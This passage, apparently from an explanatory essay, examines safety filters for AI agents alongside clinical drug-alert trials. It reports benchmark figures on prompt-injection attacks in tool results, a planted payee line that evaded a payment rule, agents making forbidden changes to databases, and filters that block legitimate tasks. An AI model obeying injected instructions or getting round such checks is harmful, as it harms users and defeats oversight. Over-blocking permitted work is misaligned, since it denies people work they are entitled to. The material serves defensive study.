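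Good decisions are also harder to count than correctly named pictures. The researchers knew the one right answer for each picture, but if a technician isolates a server and nothing goes wrong, the hospital still doesn't know whether resetting the credentials would have been better. The definition also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A filter that prevents one permanent loss of records may be worth having even if it delays several restarts and so counts as doing more counterfactual harm than good.

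### A near hard stop on two drugs

The clearest evidence from real work comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and published in 2010. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. When a clinician prescribed both, a pharmacist normally phoned to warn about the risk, but some clinicians continued to prescribe both.

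The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this standard practice or to a new alert in the ordering software. Penn Medicine calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes two ways around the block. The clinician could phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option only seven times.

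| | Near hard stop | Phone call from a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians whose orders triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The reordering rate was 43 per cent with the alert and 86.5 per cent without it, so the alert cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in the odds after statistical adjustment. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

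The trial was meant to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it after about six because four patients in the alert group had received drugs they needed late or not at all. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert, about one in 13 of those patients was affected. The board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought leaving the other group without it was unethical.

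The four patients' records showed no clot or infection that the delays could have caused. The researchers also did not compare how many patients bled in the two groups, so the trial does not show which practice was safer. Its main measure could not show this either, because it counted every clinician who did not reorder within ten minutes as a success, whether they had dropped a dangerous combination or given up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

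The hospitals kept the phone call. About 300 of their patients a year still receive both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom says hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where no alternative exists. The article's example is prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

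The delays were unusual among studies of drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that nearly all found better prescribing, and names this trial as an exception. In another exception, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Most of the alerts in the review interrupted clinicians, but an ordinary interruption still lets them continue with the order.

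### Overriding and approving by habit

Clinicians very often override alerts about drug interactions, at rates between 55 and 98 per cent in studies from several continents. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of records from a hospital in Medina, where physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or about 92 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review and meta-analysis, also starts from the observation that prescribers override most of these alerts, although the alerts can be useful.

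A high override rate can result from poor alerts rather than careless clinicians. Pharmaceutical Press reports that only 28 of 382 alerts in one emergency department were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90 per cent of all the alerts, and reviewers judged most of these overrides correct.

People may start overriding blocks without reading them. Suppose a filter blocks 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and staff override 90 of the blocks. If they examine each case well, all 10 harmful actions stay blocked, but if they override without looking, about 9 of the 10 go ahead. The override rate is 90 per cent in both cases, so a hospital that monitors only this rate can't tell which is happening.

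*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and observed the nurses at only one time, so busier shifts, rather than the alerts, may explain some of the difference.

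People who approve the actions of AI agents could develop the same habit, because frequent requests for approval tire them too. They may develop it even more easily than prescribers who override drug alerts. A prescriber has thought of the order and knows why the patient needs it, while a technician may know nothing about an agent's action beyond what the request contains and can approve it with one click. But the technician has no order of their own to defend, so they may find it easier to refuse. The clinical override rates therefore show that the habit is a serious possibility among people who supervise agents, but not how common it is.

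The hospital could measure the habit directly by occasionally adding requests that nobody should approve, with the actions disabled, and counting how many the technicians reject. It could also reduce the number of requests. Designers have proposed ranking alerts by severity, asking for a justification only when the danger is high, and suppressing alerts according to how each prescriber has responded before. The first two direct attention to the serious cases. The last is risky in a security filter because a technician who approves everything would gradually stop receiving the warnings they most need.

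### Showing what the filter withheld

The hospital's strict filter leaves the technician with only the credential reset. If the screen shows nothing else, the technician may think that the agent never considered isolation, or that the reset is the best response rather than the only one that passed. Showing that isolation was blocked because its probability of an outage could be as high as 0.12, above the limit of 0.10, corrects both mistakes. It also lets the technician notice when the filter has used wrong information. If the wards switched to a local copy of the records an hour ago, for example, the technician may know that the estimate is out of date.

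The display also saves time. A technician who has isolated servers before will probably look for that option, and may try to do it through another tool if it seems to be missing. If the display shows that the option is blocked and whom to ask about it, the technician can ask right away.

There are good reasons not to show the technician the blocked wipe. It would appear with a score of 0.85 next to an approved response with a score of 0.65, which could encourage the technician to see the filter as an obstacle. A longer list also takes more time to read during an attack. The reason for a block can leak a secret, so the explanation shown to the technician may have to be less precise than the one the filter records.

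In the picture-naming study, people did worse when they could choose options outside the list. The study varied what people were allowed to choose, not what they could see, so it doesn't show that hiding the excluded options helps. In the wildfire game, players could see the excluded tiles but couldn't select them, and they still did better than people who had a free choice. The game gave no reasons for the exclusions, and neither study compared visible and hidden exclusions under the same rules, so the effect of showing excluded options remains uncertain.

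For a security filter, it seems better on balance to show blocked options with a short reason but without their scores. The technician needs the reason to spot an error, but the score makes a blocked option tempting. An option that the technician has no permission to know about should stay hidden.

### Overrides that leave a record

Showing a blocked option matters more if somebody can unblock it. An override would let the technician isolate the server despite the limit, after giving a reason that the system stores with the technician's name. This protects against counterfactual harm, since a person who is right can still act. The alert in Philadelphia allowed exceptions, but it still endangered the four patients by making a drug they needed slow or awkward to prescribe. An override therefore has to be quick enough for the emergency it is meant for.

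The record also helps correct the filter, because overrides provide otherwise missing evidence about the actions it blocks. If technicians override the filter to isolate 50 servers and only one outage follows, the filter's risk estimate for isolation is probably too high. This evidence is biased, however. Technicians presumably override the filter when they have reason to think an action is safe, so the same action could be riskier in the cases they left blocked.

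The stored reasons may be less useful than they look. In Medina, physicians most often said that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose (27.1 per cent). *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. The reason they most often chose from a menu was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". These are promises, and the menu choice alone doesn't show whether anyone kept them. The 98 comments that users typed were more informative. Some users wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others that the decision belonged to another physician.

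A more basic objection is that an override turns a security constraint into a penalty. Anyone who wants an action enough can exceed the limit by typing a sentence, so the filter no longer guarantees anything about the actions that take effect. An intruder who can deceive the technician, for example by planting false messages in the logs, could also get the technician to remove the block. The hospital can use a record of the override to find out what went wrong, but not to restore deleted patient data.

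How much this matters depends on whether the blocked action can be right and whether its harm can be undone. Isolation at 0.12 is a good candidate for an override because the limit is arbitrary at that level of detail and the technician can reconnect the server. Requiring a second person's approval would make habitual overrides less likely, if that person can answer within minutes. There should be no override for wiping a server that holds the only copy of patient records, just as Strom would keep hard stops for prescriptions like isotretinoin in pregnancy. The technician can make a backup first.

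## Measuring what safety costs in usefulness

A filter that rejects every action never lets a violation through, so a count of violations means little without a measure of the good work that the filter prevents. Researchers mostly use four measures:

- The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the filter lets through.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it rejects.
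- Task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it with and without an attack, because an attack can distract an agent from its task even when the attacker gains nothing.
- Delay is the extra time the filter causes, including the time the agent spends on new attempts after a rejection.

A filter's false alarm rate can look much better per action than per task. If a filter wrongly rejects 3 per cent of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that needs 20 acceptable actions for a task has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

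A false alarm doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks, because the agent might have failed anyway. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent directing a robot completed 61.9 per cent of harmless tasks without a filter. It completed 50.7 per cent with a filter that had a false-alarm rate of 18.1 per cent, and 45.2 per cent with one that had a rate of 26.8 per cent. These drops are almost exactly what one would expect if the false alarms fell at random and each ended the task, since about 62 per cent of the stopped tasks would otherwise have succeeded.

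Counting safety gains and lost work in the same runs helps measure the tradeoff. In *AgentGuard*, reviewers of 300 coding runs found that the filter made 129 of them safer, and 100 of those also kept all their harmless work. Across all 300 runs, 55 lost some harmless work, often because the agent gave up after a rejection when it could have continued with the rest.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

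Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the rest.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The filter judges 97 per cent of the recommendations correctly, but only 95 of its 392 alarms, or 24 per cent, are right. With $b$ for the share of recommendations that are harmful, $c$ for the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

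$$\frac{b\,c}{b\,c+(1-b)\,f}$$

Catching all 100 harmful recommendations would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 25 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.3 per cent would raise it to 76 per cent. When harm is rare, a designer who wants people to take alarms seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

The share of alarms that are right also changes with how many recommendations are harmful. If an attack made 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations harmful, 89 per cent of the alarms would be right. A technician who had learned to dismiss alarms in quiet months, when three in four are false, would then be dismissing mostly real ones.

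A filter with a low share can still be worth using. This one causes about three needless rejections for each harmful recommendation it stops. That ratio is easy to justify if checking a rejection takes two minutes and the harm prevented is a hospital-wide outage, but hard to justify if each rejection delays urgent treatment.

Many false alarms come from actions that resemble harmful ones. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a learned judge and examines 307 of its false alarms. In 134 of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and in 79 it had encountered something suspicious but handled it safely.

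### The trade-off curve

A designer can usually exchange false alarms for misses by moving a threshold. For the hospital server, the threshold is the limit $q$ on the upper end of each response's probability of cutting clinical service. Write $p_i^+$ for that upper end. The best score the agent can still recommend is

$$V(q)=\max\{\text{score}_i:\ p_i^+\le q\}$$

| Limit | Responses that pass | Recommendation | Score |
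|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | None | None | – |
| From 0.03 | Reset | Reset | 0.65 |
| From 0.12 | Reset, isolate | Isolate | 0.80 |
| From 0.20 | Reset, isolate, watch | Isolate | 0.80 |
| From 0.30 | All four | Wipe | 0.85 |

The curve rises in steps. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 gains nothing, while raising it from 0.11 to 0.12 gains 0.15.

The Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, is the value gained per unit of extra permitted risk. Between the steps of this curve the average gains are

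$$\text{reset to isolate: }\frac{0.80-0.65}{0.12-0.03}\approx 1.67,\qquad \text{isolate to wipe: }\frac{0.85-0.80}{0.30-0.12}\approx 0.28$$

Moving from reset to isolation therefore adds six times as much usefulness per unit of extra risk as moving from isolation to the wipe.

The multiplier $\lambda$ can also be read as the penalty for an outage, measured on the agent's scoring scale. An agent that maximised the score minus $\lambda p_i^+$ would choose the wipe for any $\lambda$ below 0.28, isolation for any between 0.28 and 1.67, and the reset above that. The hospital's limit of 0.10 rules out isolation, so the hospital acts as if the penalty were at least 1.67. It can set the limit without knowing this figure, but the figure is a useful check. If the hospital's managers think the penalty should be about 1.0, their limit is too strict.

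In a single incident, the hospital must choose one step. Over many similar incidents, it could isolate the server in seven out of nine and reset the credentials in the other two. The upper-end risk would then average 0.10 and the score 0.767. Similarly, Ray proves that in a fully specified model, the best trade-off curve for filters consists of straight segments, and that a filter can reach any point on it by choosing at random, once per task, between at most two fixed rules.

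Ray also derives when such a filter should block. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is a violation, $w$ the cost of blocking an acceptable action, and $\lambda$ the price of a violation. The filter should block when

$$\lambda p-w(1-p)\ \ge\ \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is how much worse the rest of the task is expected to go after a block than after an approval. With $w=1$, $\lambda=9$ and $\Gamma=0$, the filter blocks from a probability of 0.10. If a block tends to provoke trouble later, so that $\Gamma=1$, it should wait until 0.20.

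Recordings of an agent that ran without a filter are not enough to work out $\Gamma$. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a filter blocks one of their actions. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Their unfiltered recordings and their judges' error rates are the same, but enforcing safety reduces usefulness more in the system that tries again. A designer therefore has to run the agent with the filter in place to measure $\Gamma$.

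### Attacks stopped and tasks lost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, office and messaging tasks in which tool results can contain an attacker's instructions. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare FORGE, their provenance monitor, with two alternatives. The first, the information-flow policy from FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The second, a simple tool filter, has a language model read the user's request and list the tools the agent may use.

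The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers ran each set-up five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks that included the benchmark's "tool knowledge" attack. In the results below, the agent's software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
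|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

FORGE's provenance policy is clearly better than the information-flow policy here, because the agent completes far more tasks and the difference in attacks is within the variation between runs. The comparison with the tool filter is closer. Adding the tool filter reduces ordinary task completion by 10.3 points and successful attacks by 11.0 points, or about one point of task completion lost for each point of attacks stopped. Moving from the tool filter to the provenance policy reduces task completion by another 10.9 points but successful attacks by only 2.2 more, or about five points lost for each point stopped.

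That figure assumes equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tasks. If one request in 1,000 contained such an attack, the provenance policy would lose roughly 5,000 more ordinary tasks than the tool filter for each additional attack it stopped. That loss could be justified for an agent that can empty a bank account, but hardly for one that arranges meetings.

However, the tool filter may do worse against an attacker who knows about it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the filter has to allow the payment tool, and unlike the provenance policy, it does not check who receives the money.

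A filter can also help the user when the agent is under attack. Without the repeated request, the unfiltered agent completed 56.9 per cent of its attacked tasks, and the tool filter raised this to 63.5 per cent. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to finish the user's task, so blocking the attack can let the agent finish it.

FORGE's own checks took a median of less than a millisecond in a separate test. On AgentDojo, the median run took about 6 per cent longer with the provenance policy, but the mean rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, so a minority of runs must have become much slower. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to the steps the agent takes after a rejection. Filters that consult a language model are slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one that reads the whole conversation before each change, and it added 74 per cent to the running time. Their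 own compiled rules took microseconds.

Yu and colleagues also tested their compiled rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They compared the rules with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 64.9% | 46.5% |
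| Progent, automatic policies | 62.5% | 52.1% | 5.6% |
| Compiled rules | 70.8% | 67.4% | 0.0% |

There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so chance could explain the 8.3-point difference between the compiled rules and no filter, as well as the gap between the compiled rules and Progent on those tasks.

The compiled rules reached zero successful attacks partly by making one task impossible. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. Progent's policy could not restrict the recipient, so attacks got through. The compiled rules blocked payments to the attacker's account but also blocked the legitimate payment. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent also made the payment the attacker requested, but to somebody the user had paid before. The policy allowed this, and the benchmark did not count it as a successful attack.

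Ray's AgentDojo runs show how much a poor judge can reduce an agent's usefulness. The agent, a local model with 7 billion parameters, ran 949 attacked tasks with each filter. A judge with 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12 per cent of calls and kept task success at 24.3 per cent, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 was not statistically significant.

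The 3-billion-parameter judge lowered task success by 7.4 percentage points, which is 29 per cent of the tasks the agent could do without it. Ray also compared 389 matched tasks with and without this judge. In 34 of them an attack succeeded only without the judge, and in 5 an attack succeeded only with it. Blocking a call can lead an agent to take actions it would not otherwise have taken.

A strict limit on missed violations can force even an accurate judge to block everything if there are too few harmful examples for calibration. Ray used conformal prediction to calibrate 23 judges on AgentDojo's instructions. When the limit on missed violations was 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. The benchmark has only 35 harmful instructions, and Ray used half of them at a time for calibration. With 17 examples, the lowest miss rate that could be guaranteed was $1/18$, or 5.6 per cent,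 even for a judge that missed none of them.

### When a filter raises task success

In $\tau^2$-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and must follow the company's written policy. The benchmark measures task completion mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

LeanGuard checks each call against rules written in Lean. Sankar and colleagues tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database without LeanGuard, and none with it. This follows from the design, because LeanGuard lets through only calls that satisfy the rules the researchers used to count violations. A language model also judged the runs against the full written policy, and flagged 9.7 per cent of them without LeanGuard and 6.5 per cent with it. An audit found that some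 of the flags on runs with LeanGuard were mistaken.

The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without LeanGuard. When LeanGuard gave no reason for a rejection, they completed 68.9 per cent, a statistically significant loss. When it returned the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9 per cent. That was not significantly different from the result without LeanGuard, but the uncertainty still allows for a real loss of about four points.

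Feedback led to higher task success than a bare denial for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The overall advantage of two points could be due to chance, but other counts also favour feedback. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the agents later carried out 9.1 per cent of the rejected actions properly, up from 5.5 per cent. The largest model did 4.7 points worse with feedback. However, in most of the tasks that it solved only with bare denials, no call was denied in its run with feedback, so the feedback can't explain those failures.

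*Reason Less, Verify More* makes the stronger claim that a filter can raise task success. On the airline tasks, it tested four simple checks, such as whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many trials showed almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has repeated that test.

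Blocking forbidden actions raised the success rate because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids. If the agent wrongly cancels a booking, the database is left incorrect and no error message appears. In the smaller model's unfiltered runs, 78 per cent of failures were silent in this way. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to finish the task correctly. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked an action, in which success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent.

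Palumbo and colleagues found the same pattern with FORGE and three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose from 38.6 per cent without FORGE to 69.7 per cent with it. In the other 117, success was 84.8 per cent with or without FORGE.

The shop's tools already refuse many forbidden requests themselves, so a filter has fewer silent errors to prevent there.

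| Filter | Agents | Airline, without and with filter | Shop, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple checks | GPT-4o mini (airline) | 29.6%, 42.0% | 62.5%, 57.8% (8 tasks) |
| FORGE | Three leading models | 74.7%, 81.5% | 86.3%, 87.4% |
| LeanGuard with feedback | Five Qwen models | 68.8%, 71.2% | 73.9%, 66.0% |

All three filters did better at the airline than at the shop. Much of the loss from the simple checks at the shop came from a coding error that blocked corrected requests. LeanGuard's loss there may be partly due to a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's policy.

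The claim in *Reason Less, Verify More* therefore holds, but only under certain conditions. The tools must allow forbidden actions, software must be able to check the rule using the database, and the tasks must tempt the agent to break it. The check must also be accurate. One check in the study was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another, about baggage, was right in only 2 of 42. Finally, the agent must be able to find a permitted alternative when a check blocks it. In one task, a check blocked the agent repeatedly and it never found one.

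Part of the gain also comes from how the benchmark defines success. It counts a forbidden refund as a failure, though a customer who lies to get one would find the unfiltered agent more useful. The filter makes the agent more useful to the company, whose policy defines the correct result.

The benchmark also misses some violations. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 unfiltered trials in which the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the shop's policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of them full marks because a lookup does not change the database.

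A filter with narrow permissions can reduce usefulness much more. Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard on seven of the 14 fields in DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and let the agents read but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9 per cent of cases, down from 57.9 per cent, but the agents completed only 12.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1 per cent. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks seldom require changes, they completed as many as before.

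### Rules that fired on 29 per cent of harmless runs

Zheng and colleagues, in their paper on outdated approvals, cite a much less encouraging result from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules in temporal logic. Each requires approval before one class of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending information out, or operating a device. They applied the rules to AgentDojo's published recordings of GPT-4o without running any agent.

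At least one rule fired in 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3 per cent (36) of the 123 harmless runs. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2.4 per cent of the flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general might help people choose runs to review but should not block anything.

The rules fired on so many harmless runs mostly because of the recordings used. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve a proposed action. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore forbids every payment. On the banking tasks, which often involve making a payment, the rules fired in 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. In recordings from $\tau$-bench, the forerunner of $\tau^2$-bench, customers gave permission before a change in 52.5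 per cent of conversations, so the same rules would have approvals to check.

Flagging only payments to anyone who had not appeared earlier in the account records worked better than flagging every payment. On the banking tasks, this narrower rule cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44 to 24 per cent, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. But when the researchers planted a line that made the attacker look like a known payee, 94 per cent of the runs that the rule had previously flagged passed. They fixed this, without changing the other figures, by trusting only the results of lookups that the agent had actually made.

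The 29.3 per cent also does not measure lost tasks, because a live agent might have asked for approval and then continued, or it might have given up. The result is therefore compatible with the gains at the airline, which came from specific rules that the software could check against the database. The rules behind the 29.3 per cent were general ones about approvals, and the recordings contained no approvals.

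### What the benchmarks leave out about advice

Almost all of these tests measure agents that act without a person choosing from a list of recommendations. When the filter rejects a call, the agent tries something else, and the benchmark checks the result.

Pass-or-fail scoring is also a crude measure of advice. If the hospital's filter replaces isolation with a credential reset, the technician still gets an acceptable response, but it scores 0.65 instead of 0.80. A benchmark with a single correct final state would count the reset as either a full success or a complete failure. Few tests apply a limit on the probability of harm, although Bengio and colleagues did measure how reward and deaths change with such a limit in a game with exploding rewards.

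Advice can do harm without any tool call. Sankar and colleagues separately examined DTap attacks on customer service and travel agents that depended only on the agent's answer. These succeeded in 41.0 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it. Across DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and in none of them did it let through a call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a false statement of company policy or a manipulated diagnosis.

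The people in these benchmarks are simulated too. In the LeanGuard tests on $\tau^2$-bench, a language model played the customer, and a separate model call replaced the screen where the customer confirms a change. A simulated customer does not get tired of approval requests. The trial of the near hard stop on two drugs, by contrast, involved real clinicians and patients.

To measure a filter on advice, researchers would have to record what people decide with it and without it. Suppose technicians who see only the credential reset carry it out half the time and otherwise keep watching the server. The average score is then 0.525, not the 0.65 of the recommendation. With the upper ends of the intervals, the average probability of an outage is

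$$0.5(0.03)+0.5(0.20)=0.115$$

which is above the hospital's limit of 0.10, although every recommendation met it.
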